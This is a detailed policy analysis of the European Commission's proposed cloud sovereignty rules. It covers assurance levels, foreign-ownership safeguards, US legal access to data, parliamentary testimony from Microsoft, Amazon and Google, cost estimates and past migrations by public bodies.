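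The rules on data centres could even help the hyperscalers. *Europe's cloud problem is not capacity, it's control*, by the freedom-of-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, urged the Commission to focus on governance instead of expanding infrastructure. The published text offers faster permits in special zones to operators regardless of ownership. A project can also gain strategic status by meeting two of five criteria, none of which concerns ownership. More data centres in Europe would ease a shortage of computing power, but American companies could own many of them.

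#### Buying from more than one provider

Spreading purchases over several suppliers would address concentration more directly. Article 29 requires governments to consider in their risk assessments whether this strategy is appropriate, but they do not have to adopt it or explain why they have not. Recital 65 extends the strategy to procurement procedures in general, but a town that buys at level 1 would have no clear legal duty to consider it.

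Warso and Irion would make using several providers the default. A ministry would then have to justify relying on one supplier, rather than the expense of a second, as it would today. It might buy email from one company and storage from another, or keep a copy of an important system ready to run on a second cloud.

Running two systems could be expensive. Staff would need to know both, and each system would need its own security checks. From January 2027, the Data Act will ban charges for switching providers, but providers will still be allowed to pass on the cost of moving data between two clouds that a customer uses at the same time. A small town with one IT employee would probably need an exemption.

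Using several providers by default could also fail to reduce the dependence. A ministry that divided its work between Microsoft and Amazon would be better protected against a technical failure or a price increase, but it would be just as exposed to an American order that covered both. To reduce that risk, legislators would have to require at least one provider that is not controlled by the same foreign state as the others.

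### Chips and servers

The European Commission excludes hardware from the assurance levels. Warso and Irion object that dependence on hardware and software are closely connected. A European cloud provider with its own programmers may still be unable to grow if it cannot buy American processors.

The US government has already shown that it might restrict sales of AI chips to EU countries. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule under which 17 of the 27 member states would have faced limits on imports of advanced AI chips from the US. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. Existing servers would keep working under such limits, so a chip embargo would harm a cloud more slowly than a shutdown of its software. The harm would grow as demand rose and machines wore out.

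The Commission instead plans to deal with hardware by revising the Cybersecurity Act and the Chips Act. There is also a practical reason to exclude hardware. If level 4 required European control over processors as well as software, probably no provider of advanced computing could reach it. ICLE argues that insulation from the outside world "is not realistically available" for the most important cloud and AI services.

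Warso and Irion ask for an assessment of critical hardware and its supply chains, which need not mean a ban on foreign chips. A provider could list where its essential components come from, keep spare parts and show how long it could operate without new deliveries. A defence ministry would then know whether its level 4 service could run for a month or for three years under an embargo. The auditor would need supply-chain expertise, and the provider's own suppliers might refuse to give it the information it needs.

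### The Commission's powers and political pressure

Critics worry about the Commission's power to admit associated third countries to level 3 because the Commission would use it after Parliament and the Council had finished negotiating. A government that wanted access for its companies could offer tariff concessions or threaten new tariffs. Warso and Irion similarly say that the Commission's role in keeping the system consistent would expose it to geopolitical pressure.

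Article 18's six conditions and the vote by national representatives are real safeguards, but the vote is a weaker check than it sounds. If governments are too divided to give an opinion, EU rules usually let the Commission go ahead unless a simple majority opposes it. Parliament would have no veto.

Past decisions on personal data give the critics some support. The Commission twice approved arrangements for sending data to the United States that the Court of Justice later struck down, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. The EU's General Court did uphold a third arrangement in 2025, but the first operated for 15 years before the Court of Justice ended it. A ministry could store a lot of data with a wrongly admitted provider in far less time.

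Warso and Irion propose requiring the Commission to consult the public before each decision and to publish its assessment of every condition. Competitors, members of Parliament and courts could then see how it had dealt with an inconvenient fact, such as a country's power to impose sanctions, though a determined Commission could still make the decision it wanted.

Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, wants these decisions and recognised services reassessed periodically. As drafted, the Act would require the Commission to reconsider a country only when "available information" showed that it no longer qualified. Scheduled reviews would oblige officials to look for such information. For services, the change would matter most at level 1, since Article 20 already requires yearly reviews at the other levels.

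#### An independent board

The Commission would decide which countries qualify and settle disputes over recognition. It could therefore be negotiating tariffs with the United States while ruling on whether an American-linked service met the criteria. Warso and Irion would have an independent board of national authorities handle coordination.

One model is the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities and can make binding decisions when they disagree about a case. A similar board for cloud services would separate individual rulings from trade negotiations, but it might be slower, and some members could vote to protect companies in their own countries.

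The amendment would work only with a second one requiring the new authorities to be independent. EU law requires data-protection authorities to be fully independent of their governments, but Article 25 of the cloud proposal requires the new authorities to be "impartial", and the word "independent" appears only in Recital 59. A government could therefore give the job to a department in its economics ministry, and a board made up of such departments would hardly be independent.

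### What European cloud providers want

European providers share some of these concerns but are happier with the upper levels. CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), published the day after the proposal, calls the definition of level 3 "robust". The association's main complaint is that buyers would not have to check whether a European service existed before choosing a foreign one.

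CISPE wants public buyers to be required to look for European services, which it distinguishes from requiring them to prefer those services. A town renewing a Microsoft contract might have to search the public register and record why the European services it found were unsuitable. This would cost little and be easier to defend under trade law than excluding foreign bidders. But it would also be easy to evade, because an official who wanted to keep Microsoft could give the same brief explanation every time.

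The association also objects to calling levels 1 and 2 "sovereign", because it thinks almost any vendor could reach them. The articles use the neutral term "Union assurance level", but in the financial statement the European Commission calls the whole register a repository of "recognised sovereign services". A supplier could quote that phrase in an advertisement for a level 1 service. Legislators could prevent this by reserving "sovereign" for levels 3 and 4, which would also help private customers who never read the criteria.

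A more technical complaint is that the rules leave a gap for indirect suppliers, which CISPE calls a "dangerous backdoor". Annex II counts a company as a subcontractor only if it has a direct contract with the provider. If a European provider bought computing power from a European reseller, which in turn bought it from Amazon, the ownership rules would not apply to Amazon because it would have no contract with the provider. At level 2, even the safeguards against foreign interference might not apply, because neither the provider nor its direct subcontractor would be under foreign control.

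The European Commission's rule on technical support covers such chains by including "subsequent sub-outsourcing arrangements". Using the same words in the rules on ownership and infrastructure would close most of the gap. Providers would then have to investigate their suppliers' suppliers, which would be harder for small firms.

CISPE also wants auditors to examine each service and publish detailed results. The proposal already ties recognition to a particular service, even though the title of Article 17 refers to providers. It does not require the audit reports to be published. A hospital would see in the register that a service had reached level 2, but not how the provider would resist a foreign order. A published summary that left out details an attacker could use would help the hospital compare services.

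Finally, the association wants other countries and competing companies to be able to challenge a recognition. Other countries could already object before a service was recognised, but competitors would have no formal role in the procedure. Giving them one would involve people with the knowledge and motive to find a hidden owner or a misleading claim. It would also give established providers, including European ones, a way to delay a new rival.

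## Whether safeguards can protect a service owned abroad

In Recital 48 of the proposal, the European Commission writes that the special versions of their clouds that foreign-owned providers have launched for Europe "do not address the core sovereignty issues", because foreign laws still reach the data and a foreign state could still disrupt the service. Level 2 nonetheless accepts a foreign-controlled provider that can show it has prevented both, and the Commission expects American companies to qualify.

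The two positions are compatible if Recital 48 describes the products now on sale and level 2 describes something stricter that American companies could still build. They conflict if ownership itself exposes the data. Annex III recommends making providers unable to obey a foreign order, but no engineering could then achieve this for a foreign-owned provider. Auditors would have to fail every American company or accept safeguards that leave it able to obey. Warso and Irion think level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the hyperscalers, which they consider a flaw.

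### The arrangements on sale

Amazon opened its AWS European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with the first data centres in Germany. In a May hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), its managers told French deputies under oath that the cloud is physically separate from Amazon's others and offers more than 100 of the company's 200 or so services. They also said that only European staff run it, and that these staff have a copy of all the source code. But Amazon.com owns the cloud's German companies outright, according to *Amazon Web Services*, a set of sovereignty scores from the French software firm Abilian.

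Microsoft relies more on contracts and on where it keeps data. Its EU Data Boundary, completed in 2025, is meant to keep customers' data in the EU and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association, which include Switzerland. In its contracts, Microsoft promises to respect EU law and to challenge foreign demands for data in court. It could probably reach level 1 this way, but that level's data rule covers only the EU, so Microsoft would have to keep the data out of those four countries unless the public body required otherwise. These promises would not be enough for level 2.

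In the remaining arrangement, a European company runs licensed American software. S3NS uses Google's technology and belongs to Thales, a French defence company whose largest shareholder is the French state. Bleu, created by Orange and Capgemini, and Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, run Microsoft's cloud and office programs.

No service has an EU assurance level yet, because the proposal is not law. France's SecNumCloud certificate, which also limits foreign ownership, is the nearest existing test.

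| Service | Owner | SecNumCloud status | Highest plausible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AWS European Sovereign Cloud** | Amazon | Ruled out by ownership | 2 |
| **Microsoft's public cloud** | Microsoft | Ruled out by ownership | 1, or 2 with far more separation |
| **S3NS** | Thales, with 5% held by Google | Qualified since December 2025 | 3 |
| **Bleu** | Orange and Capgemini | Not yet qualified in May 2026 | 3 |
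| **Delos** | SAP | None; built for German public bodies | 3 |

The French certificate for S3NS lasts three years and covers about thirty services, but no finished applications such as office suites. German public bodies usually ask for a report under C5, a national standard that tests a cloud's security without limiting who may own it.

Two of the European Commission's criteria could still keep the licensed clouds out of level 3. One is the control test, under which a vital supply agreement can amount to control if the supplier also has structural links to the provider. S3NS depends on Google's software, and Google's 5% stake is just large enough that S3NS must declare it. Google has only an observer's seat, with no vote or veto, so an auditor would probably find that Thales alone has control. Bleu avoids the problem because Microsoft owns no part of it.

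The other criterion is that, at level 3, outside companies providing technical support must not be under foreign control. If Bleu's engineers found a fault in Microsoft's code that they could not repair, asking Microsoft for help might breach this rule. The Commission does not specify whether sending a software update counts as support. If it does, licensed American clouds, which already cannot reach level 4, could not reach level 3 either.

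### Whether a parent company must hand over the data

American courts ask whether a company has "possession, custody, or control" of the data, wherever the servers are. A parent that can obtain a file by telling its subsidiary to send it usually has control. Moving servers to Germany therefore changes little unless the German subsidiary can refuse the parent's instructions.

Under German law, the owner of a limited company, such as the one Amazon owns, can instruct its managers and replace them. But the managers must not obey an instruction to break the law, and EU data-protection law restricts the transfer of personal data on a foreign court's order. A manager could refuse on that ground, and Amazon could tell the American court that it had tried to get the data. The court might accept this or fine the parent company until it handed the data over.

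Independent lawyers have examined the problem for two governments, including Germany's. Legal scholars at the University of Cologne advised the German interior ministry in March 2025 (ayedo, *US Access to Cloud Data*). They concluded that American authorities have far-reaching access to cloud data, including data stored in the EU (heise online, *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*). Their opinion became public through a freedom-of-information request.

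The law firm Greenberg Traurig studied Amazon's new cloud for the Dutch state. According to a minister's summary for parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2026), the firm found it unlikely, "but certainly not inconceivable", that the United States would obtain customers' data or that American sanctions would suspend the service. The minister concluded that the cloud did not offer full sovereignty. The firm did not examine Amazon's technical or organisational measures, according to CIO Platform's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud investigated for SLM Rijk* (2026).

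Szczepanski (2026) reports in *Sovereign cloud* that some critics of the hyperscalers called the Dutch study too lenient. The ministry took the study offline, clarified the accompanying message and republished the study unchanged.

The two opinions are compatible because the Cologne scholars examined how far American power extends, while the Dutch study estimated how likely the United States is to use it. Level 2 requires a provider to prevent access, so a finding that access is unlikely would not satisfy a strict auditor. But it is useful to a government deciding whether an activity needs level 2 or level 3.

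Other lawyers think the danger is overstated. Mondaq's *Cloud Usage and Digital Sovereignty*, a briefing for Swiss authorities, argues that a general ban on American clouds would be inappropriate, because legal safeguards limit what investigators can demand under the CLOUD Act. CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* adds that customers can protect their data with technical tools. These arguments are good when the concern is criminal investigations, but weaker for a foreign ministry, whose main worry is intelligence gathering under FISA 702, which needs no individual warrants.

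On 25 May 2026 the Dutch government blocked Kyndryl's planned purchase of Solvinity, according to Jones Day's *Dutch Government Blocks U.S. Acquisition of Cloud Provider* (2026). Dutch members of parliament had warned that an American owner could expose citizens' data to CLOUD Act requests.

### What the companies have admitted and disclosed

Anton Carniaux testified to the French Senate in June 2025 about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the state body that buys for schools and town halls, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that Microsoft's representatives admitted they could not oppose a valid American order.

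Eleven months later, Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy leading the inquiry, raised the same problem with all three hyperscalers. She asked whether they would be legally obliged to hand over French data if an American judge upheld a demand for it after all appeals had been exhausted.

Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, did not answer yes or no. She said that Microsoft passes demands for data on to the customer and challenges them in court, and that it had won a case over a FISA order in the American federal courts. She added that Microsoft could not supply readable data if the customer held the encryption key. Together, she said, these barriers left practically no possibility of a transfer.

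Arnaud David of Amazon said the situation had never arisen. He argued that the law requires a company to provide only data it can technically access, and that Amazon's servers prevent its own staff from accessing customers' data. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said his company cooperates with judges in every country where it operates. Chatelain concluded that all three would comply.

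The companies also gave the Assemblée nationale some figures:

- **Microsoft** said it had never handed over data from European public administrations. It mentioned one case involving a private company in the previous three years.
- **Amazon** said that no demand had led it to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. David said this included secret demands.
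- **Google** said American law let it publish only a broad range for FISA requests, from 0 to 500, and that its French staff knew nothing more precise.

Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, doubted that a company could publish exact counts when some demands are secret. Managers from Microsoft and Amazon were under oath, however, so their statements are evidence that transfers of European public data are rare. The statements do not show that the safeguards work, because the companies didn't say how many demands had concerned European public bodies. A count of zero could mean that they resisted every demand or that they received none.

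### Encryption and the moment of use

Microsoft and Amazon say they encrypt all customer data. This keeps a thief who steals a disk from reading the data, but it does not protect the data from a court order if the company also has the key. By default, Amazon manages the keys itself.

A customer can hold the encryption key instead. An American court could then obtain only encrypted data, and the CLOUD Act does not oblige a provider to decrypt data it cannot read. This works well for storage. A land registry, for example, could keep its backups with Microsoft for years without Microsoft being able to read them. A customer who loses the key, however, also loses the data. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, could not tell the deputies what share of customers use this option.

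Customer-held keys protect data much less once the cloud has to process it. An AI model needs readable text, and so does a mail service that filters spam or searches an inbox. The provider's machines therefore have to decrypt the text, and whoever controls them might be able to copy it. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by letting a computer calculate with encrypted data, but it is far too slow for most everyday work. Amazon told the deputies it had no widely available version.

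Confidential computing offers partial protection. The processor sets aside a sealed area of memory and encrypts it with a key that stays inside the chip. The system releases the customer's key only after checking that the machine is running the expected versions of its software and firmware. Limantour said that the data is readable only inside the processor, so Microsoft's engineers cannot look at it with their ordinary tools.

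The customer still has to trust the chipmaker, which is usually American. Researchers have also broken this kind of protection by attaching cheap equipment to a server's memory. Such attacks require physical access to the machine, which the cloud provider has.

The check proves that the software inside the sealed area is the expected version, but not that this version is harmless. A tax office that runs its own program there can inspect the code. If the office uses Microsoft's mail service instead, it has to trust code that Microsoft wrote and could change in the next update.

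Annex III recommends that a level 2 provider be unable to hand over even encrypted data. A provider can still hand over encrypted files when only the customer holds the key, so on a strict reading, customer-held keys would not count towards level 2, although they are the best technical safeguard American companies can offer. The strict reading would protect against a foreign agency storing the files and reading them years later if the key leaked or the encryption became easier to break. Legislators could accept encrypted storage at level 2 if only the customer held the key, and keep the stricter test for data the provider has to process.

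### How long a disconnected cloud could run

De Bilbao called the probability of a "kill switch" extremely low or even nonexistent. Microsoft is expanding its European data centres by 40% by 2027, she said, and cutting off its customers would be suicidal. This is a good reason to think Microsoft would never choose to cut them off, but it is weaker evidence of what Microsoft would do if its government ordered a shutdown.

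Amazon says that its European cloud could keep running if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world, because the staff, machines and source code are all in Europe. It also promises customers twelve months' notice before it ends any service. The notice protects them if Amazon ends a service for commercial reasons, but an American order might require it to act sooner.

David's colleague Julien Lépine said that the European company's articles of association give its engineers access to the code. A sole owner can amend the articles, but in Germany the change takes effect only after it is registered. The engineers would therefore have some warning, and they would still have the copy of the code already on their machines.

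Google has promised its ordinary cloud customers access to its code if it ever has to interrupt the service. Geraud de Lescazes conceded that they would need engineers who can use it, and few towns or hospitals have them. Google and Microsoft also sell versions that run with no connection to the company, so nobody can disconnect them, as de Lescazes pointed out. These versions give the strongest protection against a shutdown, but a ministry that installs one on its own servers has to maintain the servers and buy enough capacity for its busiest days.

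At S3NS, Google places each update on a quarantined server and does not see what happens to it after that. Thales decides whether and when to install it. This makes it hard to send a harmful command from America, provided Thales inspects the updates properly. Thales has publicly promised to keep the service going for twelve months if the updates stop.

It might not stay secure for that long. Limantour said that systems without updates do not stop working immediately and that the risks would take at least several half-years to become serious. Chatelain cited the French cybersecurity agency's estimate that attackers need five days on average to find and exploit an unpatched flaw, and said other experts had told her 24 hours. Limantour replied that an attack often needs a chain of ten to twenty small steps, so defenders can stop it by blocking one of them.

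Limantour and Chatelain may both be right, because a cloud can work normally for a year while becoming easier to attack from the first week. Keeping it secure would depend on whether European engineers could write the missing security fixes themselves. Thales has access to Google's code, and Amazon's European staff have access to Amazon's. Both would need enough people who knew the code well, and S3NS would also need a licence that still allowed changes after Google had withdrawn.

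### Sanctions against a single user

A government can also order a company to stop serving one person, as when the prosecutor lost his email account. Latombe asked the three companies about Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States has also sanctioned. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed that Guillou could not open a Gmail account, even for private use. Google would let a user in that position export his data first if the law allowed it. David said he could not answer because Amazon's cloud customers are mainly businesses. De Bilbao repeated that Microsoft had not cut off the Court and offered to send a written note.

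If Google treated a court's official account like a private one, its ordinary service would fail the level 2 condition on foreign sanctions. A European subsidiary might meet it. The American sanctions on the Court bind American companies, including their foreign branches, and American citizens, but a subsidiary founded under German law is normally a separate legal person. It is therefore better protected against sanctions than against a demand for data, because in that case an American court looks at what the parent can obtain.

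The parent could still tell the subsidiary to close the account, and the managers would have to obey unless the instruction was unlawful. The EU has a blocking statute that forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions laws on its list, which the EU drew up in response to American measures against countries such as Cuba and Iran. For sanctions not on the list, the managers would need another legal reason to refuse, such as a duty in the contract with the public body.

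An owner could remove this problem by giving up its power to instruct the subsidiary. Amazon could transfer its voting rights to European trustees, much as some foreign owners of American defence contractors transfer theirs to Americans. An auditor might then decide that Amazon no longer controlled the subsidiary, which would allow the subsidiary to seek level 3.

European ownership does not remove the pressure entirely. One deputy noted that Guillou had also lost his means of payment because of American law. A company such as Bleu might hesitate to serve a sanctioned judge if it thought Microsoft could be forced to end its licence as a result.

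### Evidence that would settle the dispute

An auditor could answer most of the questions about a shutdown with a long disconnection test. A weekend test would prove little, because the difficulties grow with time. The auditor could cut every link between Amazon's European cloud and its parent for three months while real customers kept using the service. The European staff would have to fix a newly discovered security flaw, renew expiring certificates and add servers without American help. Thales could run the same test without Google's updates.

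A similar exercise could test access to data. The auditor would place a marked file in the European cloud and ask the parent company's staff to get it by any means they have, including instructing managers, using administrator accounts and sending a software update. If they got the file, the provider would fail level 2. If they could not, the auditor would know that the technical separation worked that day, but not what the managers would do under threat of a fine.

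Only an American court can decide whether a parent "controls" data held by a subsidiary with its own staff, code and keys. Microsoft litigated a related point when it refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. It won on appeal in 2016, but the Supreme Court dropped the case two years later because Congress had passed the CLOUD Act. To get a new ruling, a company would have to refuse an order and risk penalties. A dispute over an intelligence order might also stay secret.

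In the meantime, it would help if companies published how many demands concerned European public bodies, how many they challenged and how many of those challenges they lost. For FISA orders, Congress would first have to relax the secrecy rules. The US Treasury could also state in writing that its sanctions do not bind a company's European subsidiary, although a later administration could withdraw the statement.

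## Whether European providers can meet the demand, and at what cost

The European Commission estimates that levels 3 and 4 would be worth about €4.5 billion a year by 2030, but the figure could range from €2.5 billion to €6.2 billion, depending on the size of the cloud market and the public sector's share of it. European providers earned roughly €9 billion in Europe in 2024, according to Synergy, so the central estimate is about half of that. They could probably grow that much by 2030 because the whole market is growing quickly, but it is less certain that they can offer the specific services public bodies need.

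### What European companies sell

Amazon and Microsoft each offer more than 200 cloud services and Google more than 100, while the French providers OVHcloud and Scaleway offer around 80. The European Commission compared a sample of services and found that European companies cover basic infrastructure and platforms well. They lag in ready-made platforms for building AI, in linked tools for analysing data, and in "serverless" computing, where the provider runs a customer's program only when something triggers it.

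The length of American providers' catalogues exaggerates their lead over European providers, since few customers use most of the services listed. EU businesses mainly buy email, office software, file storage, databases and computing power. The Commission calls all five core infrastructure, where European providers are strong. File storage, databases and computing power fit that description, but email and office software are finished applications, and American companies dominate office software.

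Customers can often match a hyperscaler's range of services by combining several European providers, but each provider has its own tools and procedures, and the customer has to pay to connect them. A hospital with a handful of IT staff would probably need a contractor for this, though a large ministry might manage without one.

The cost of preparing a service for the upper levels varies widely. One European provider told the Commission that it would spend €20 million to €40 million adapting its existing hardware and software. Another, which specialises in sovereign services, put its total investment at €1.5 billion. All the providers consulted expected sovereign services to bring in new sales, from critical systems that are not yet in the cloud, rather than replace existing ones. About 70% of public-sector uses still run on public bodies' own machines, so there is plenty of such work, but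 winning it would not take business away from the hyperscalers.

The Commission's target of a 30% market share for European providers by 2035 looks ambitious. The demand reserved for them would be only 1.4% of the €320 billion market the Commission expects in 2030. Even if every public body bought only European services, the European share would rise from 15% to about 27%, assuming that European firms now hold 15% of public spending too. The remaining three percentage points or so would have to come from private customers.

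### The Commission's own tender

The European Commission cites its own €180 million tender as proof that graded criteria work in practice. It announced the result in April 2026, about six months after opening the tender, and says the contract demonstrated the "very high" control over the software supply chain that level 3 requires.

The tender shows that European suppliers can win a demanding contract, but its requirements were easier to meet than the proposal's would be, because its weighted score let a strong grade on one objective offset a weak grade on another. The contract also equals only about 4% of one year's expected demand at levels 3 and 4, and the EU institutions have more specialist buyers than most towns do.

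### Computing power for AI

The EU's data centres could use about 12.4 gigawatts of electricity in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts short of the capacity customers wanted. The European Commission counts capacity by location, regardless of who owns it, so these figures do not show how much AI computing European companies control.

European providers seem poorly placed to meet the demand. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of the demand for European data centres by 2028. These companies often rent space before it is built, so smaller rivals must take what remains, on worse terms. Data centres for AI can cost ten to thirty times as much as ordinary ones. Mistral, the French AI developer, has warned that the shortage of space could hold back the development and use of AI in Europe. A single ministry could probably find a European company to host its chatbot, but there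 might not be enough capacity for hundreds of public bodies looking at the same time.

#### Faster permits

The European Commission's proposal aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, which requires growth of 17% to 25% a year. Without a new law, the Commission expects capacity to grow by 12% a year, so tripling it would take almost ten years.

Articles 10 to 13 would have member states designate acceleration zones for data centres, with simpler permit procedures and a single information point for operators. The European Commission estimates that measures of this kind would cut the average time from planning to opening from 32 months to 18. But it also reports that a connection to the electricity grid takes three to five years in newer markets such as Italy and Spain, and seven to ten in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Faster permits are of little use when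 a data centre must then wait years for power, so the zones would help most where the grid has spare capacity. The proposal asks governments to take grid capacity into account.

Foreign companies could use the faster permits too, so they would probably take much of the new data centre space. More data centres would also require more foreign hardware. The Commission expects the EU to import €47 billion to €83 billion of chips and servers for them between 2025 and 2030.

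#### Sharing public computers

Public bodies that own data centres or clouds do not always use all of their capacity. Articles 34 to 36 would create the EuroCloud Federation, through which these bodies could offer spare capacity to one another. Membership would be voluntary. The European Commission would run the platform that matches offers with requests, and could charge fees to recover its costs.

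A town could then use a neighbouring region's servers without depending on a foreign company. However, the federation can share only the capacity governments have already built, and several started recently, including Italy, which set up its national public cloud in 2022, and Germany, which launched its government cloud in 2025. Public offices also tend to be busy at the same hours, so sharing works better for backups and overnight calculations than for email.

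### How the Commission estimated costs and savings

The Commission compared three options for expanding data centres and three for reducing dependence on foreign providers. According to its summary, it chose nationally run measures for data centres, some EU funding, and the strictest option on dependence. The table gives its estimates for the dependence options from 2027 to 2036, discounted to present values.

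| | Guidance only | Voluntary framework | Mandatory framework (chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Costs to public bodies** | €14–15 million | €820 million–4.4 billion | €4–18 billion |
| **Savings for public bodies** | Too small to quantify | €8–17 billion | €21–61 billion |
| **Costs to cloud providers** | €16–19 million | €67–160 million | €233–484 million |
| **Savings for cloud providers** | €2–15 million | €200–700 million | €2–5.1 billion |
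| **Costs to the Commission** | About €7 million | About €130 million | €470–760 million |

Agence Europe reported the costs of the voluntary framework alongside the savings of the mandatory one, which makes the proposal look much cheaper than the Commission thinks it is.

Even on the Commission's figures, the mandatory framework's savings would exceed its costs by only about €1 billion over ten years if all the costs were at the top of their ranges and all the savings at the bottom. Those costs would include €2.6 billion for risk assessments by private companies.

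#### The cost of moving

Most of the public bodies' costs, €3 billion to €15 billion, come from moving systems from one cloud to another. The European Commission sorted applications into three sizes:

- **Small:** 50 working days, or €20,000 to €50,000
- **Medium:** 400 days, or €200,000
- **Large:** 1,000 days, or €500,000.

It then estimated costs for a hypothetical mid-sized town with 200 IT systems, 60 of which would have to move. Most are small, and the total cost would be €4.7 million to €6 million over five years. A national agency with 72 systems to move would pay €7.3 million to €8.6 million, and a large ministry €16.6 million to €18.6 million.

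These examples seem inconsistent with the EU-wide total. That total, €3 billion to €15 billion, averages €0.5 million to €2.3 million for each of the 6,400 public bodies the Commission has in mind, less than half the cost to the town. The figures differ because the total covers only critical applications that the new rules would move to level 3 or 4. It leaves out systems moving to levels 1 and 2, which make up 90% of the town's systems.

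If all 6,400 bodies paid what the town pays, the total would be €30 billion to €38 billion. That is too high as a forecast, because many bodies already use services that should meet level 1 and others would change provider anyway when their contracts ended. But the rules would certainly cause some moves to level 2, and adding their cost could eliminate the small surplus in the pessimistic case.

The Commission says these costs are illustrative because none of the measures "obliges public authorities to port an existing cloud service". But Article 29 of its proposal requires them to do so when a risk assessment finds that an activity needs a different service.

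#### Where the savings come from

A significant part of the €21 billion to €61 billion in savings would come from joint purchasing. The European Commission assumes it would handle 2% of national public bodies' cloud and AI purchases at first and 20% after ten years, and that the discounts it obtains would grow from 10% to between 20% and 40%. If public bodies spent a steady €45 billion a year and both percentages rose evenly, joint purchasing would save roughly €8 billion to €15 billion over the ten years, before converting future savings to present value. Much of the rest would come from open-source software and shared computers.

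Public bodies could get these savings without any ownership rules, even by buying jointly from an American company. The estimates support the package as a whole, but they do not show that the savings from levels 3 and 4 would cover their costs. The case for those levels depends on the value of preventing foreign access and shutdowns, which the Commission did not estimate in monetary terms.

The estimated savings for providers also depend on a generous assumption, which the Commission would have to explain, that a national check costs at least twice as much as an EU one. The Commission estimates that an audit valid across the EU would save €8 million to €25 million per service for a provider active in 5 to 15 countries, or about €1.6 million per country. But it puts the cost of meeting the EU's requirements at no more than about €0.8 million per service.

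#### What the Scrutiny Board thought

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviewed the first version in December 2025 and called its benefit-cost ratios "not plausible", according to the opinions published by the European Commission. In its second opinion, the board wrote that the benefits still appeared overestimated and that arbitrary assumptions seemed to drive the results. It also asked how much time and money European companies would need to develop substitutes for foreign services.

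When the board approved the third version in May 2026, it still asked the European Commission to include the cost of moving systems in its overall totals. The published text does this only in part. Its table comparing the options still puts public bodies' costs between €100 million and €5 billion, although the Commission's detailed estimate goes up to €18 billion. Another table lists non-European providers' revenues as €31,956 billion between 2025 and 2036, ten times the amount implied by the market shares in the same table.

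The consultants' research behind the assessment, the European Commission's *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026), came out in August, two months after the proposal, so outsiders could not see some of the evidence until then.

#### Other estimates

The consultancy McKinsey, which the European Commission cites, estimates that AI could be worth €480 billion a year to Europe by 2030 if companies adopt it widely and European providers capture most of the value. If adoption is just as wide but Europe still depends on foreign providers, the estimate is €375 billion, and if adoption is slow, it is €80 billion to €100 billion. On these estimates, wide adoption matters far more than European ownership, so rules that made AI much harder to buy could cost Europe more than it gained from them.

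Estimates of how much more sovereign cloud services cost vary widely. Boston Consulting Group found that their list prices were 10% to 30% higher than those of ordinary cloud services. Six Amazon services compared in January 2026 cost an average of 15% more in the company's European Sovereign Cloud than in its Frankfurt data centres. These figures concern American suppliers. European providers told the Commission that sovereignty requirements should not raise their prices, and the research firm Leitmotiv found some European computing resources five to ten times cheaper than the market leaders'. In tenders that the Commission saw in confidence, price differences ranged from 10% less to 12% more. Actual bids are better evidence than list prices or sellers' assurances, but outsiders cannot check these bids because they are confidential.

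### What migrations have involved

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has gone further than most governments in leaving Microsoft. In April 2024 its cabinet decided to put LibreOffice, an open-source office suite, on about 30,000 computers. In 2025 the state moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email system to open-source software in about six months. By December it had switched almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration to LibreOffice. The state expected to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees, against a one-off investment of €9 million in 2026.

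The remaining workplaces were harder to switch because they used specialist programs that depended on Microsoft's software. The state had been preparing for years and had a public IT company to run the new systems. A hospital that first learned of its required level from a risk assessment would have neither advantage.

Munich decided in 2004 to replace Windows with Linux, an open-source operating system, and had moved about 15,000 computers by 2013. Some specialist programs still needed Windows, and staff complained about incompatible documents. In 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, at an expected cost of about €50 million. Consultants hired by the city had blamed much of the trouble on the way it organised its IT departments. Munich's switch involved desktop computers, but a change of cloud provider can run into the same problems with old programs and divided responsibilities.

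Concerns about sovereignty can also delay a move to an American cloud. Finland's Ministry of Justice chose Amazon to host the country's election system, then postponed the project over such concerns.

The European Commission also describes two systems moving from large commercial clouds to sovereign ones. The first is a heavily used application that costs about €2 million a year to run. Moving it should take the equivalent of two people working full-time for six months. The second is a public document service with 1.5 billion records and more than 100 million visits a year. Its developers are also replacing proprietary software with open-source alternatives, which should take about 8,000 hours, or four to five people for a year. Neither system holds personal data or needs to run without interruption, so a patient records system would be harder to move.

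### Whether 12 months is enough

A public body can move one well-understood system within the 12 months that Article 29 allows. The heavily used application would take less than that, but the document service would need the whole year. Both estimates assume that the body has already found a new provider. The Commission's tender took about six months, and a public body that took as long would have about six months left for the move.

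The deadline looks unrealistic for bodies with many critical systems. The European Commission spreads the costs in all its examples over five years. Its hypothetical agency has 72 systems that must reach level 2 or higher, which would take about 15,000 working days, enough work for 14 people for five years or 68 people for one year. Few agencies could hire that many specialists at once, especially while thousands of other public bodies were also hiring.

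A better rule would set a separate deadline for each system. A government could require its most exposed services to move within a year and give the others longer, provided the public body responsible for them published a timetable and had a tested plan for a shutdown before the move.

### Whether the exceptions would become routine

The exception for missing services should rarely be needed for storage, databases and basic computing once the public register fills up, since European companies already sell these. It would often be needed at first for office suites, AI platforms and specialist programs at level 3, and for almost everything at level 4.

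But the number of exceptions would understate how often European supply fell short, because a shortage would not always lead a public body to use one. The Commission plans to publish market reports to help governments avoid requiring level 3 where competition is limited or no service exists. A government that followed this advice would assign the activity to level 2, and an American-owned provider could then win the contract without an exception.

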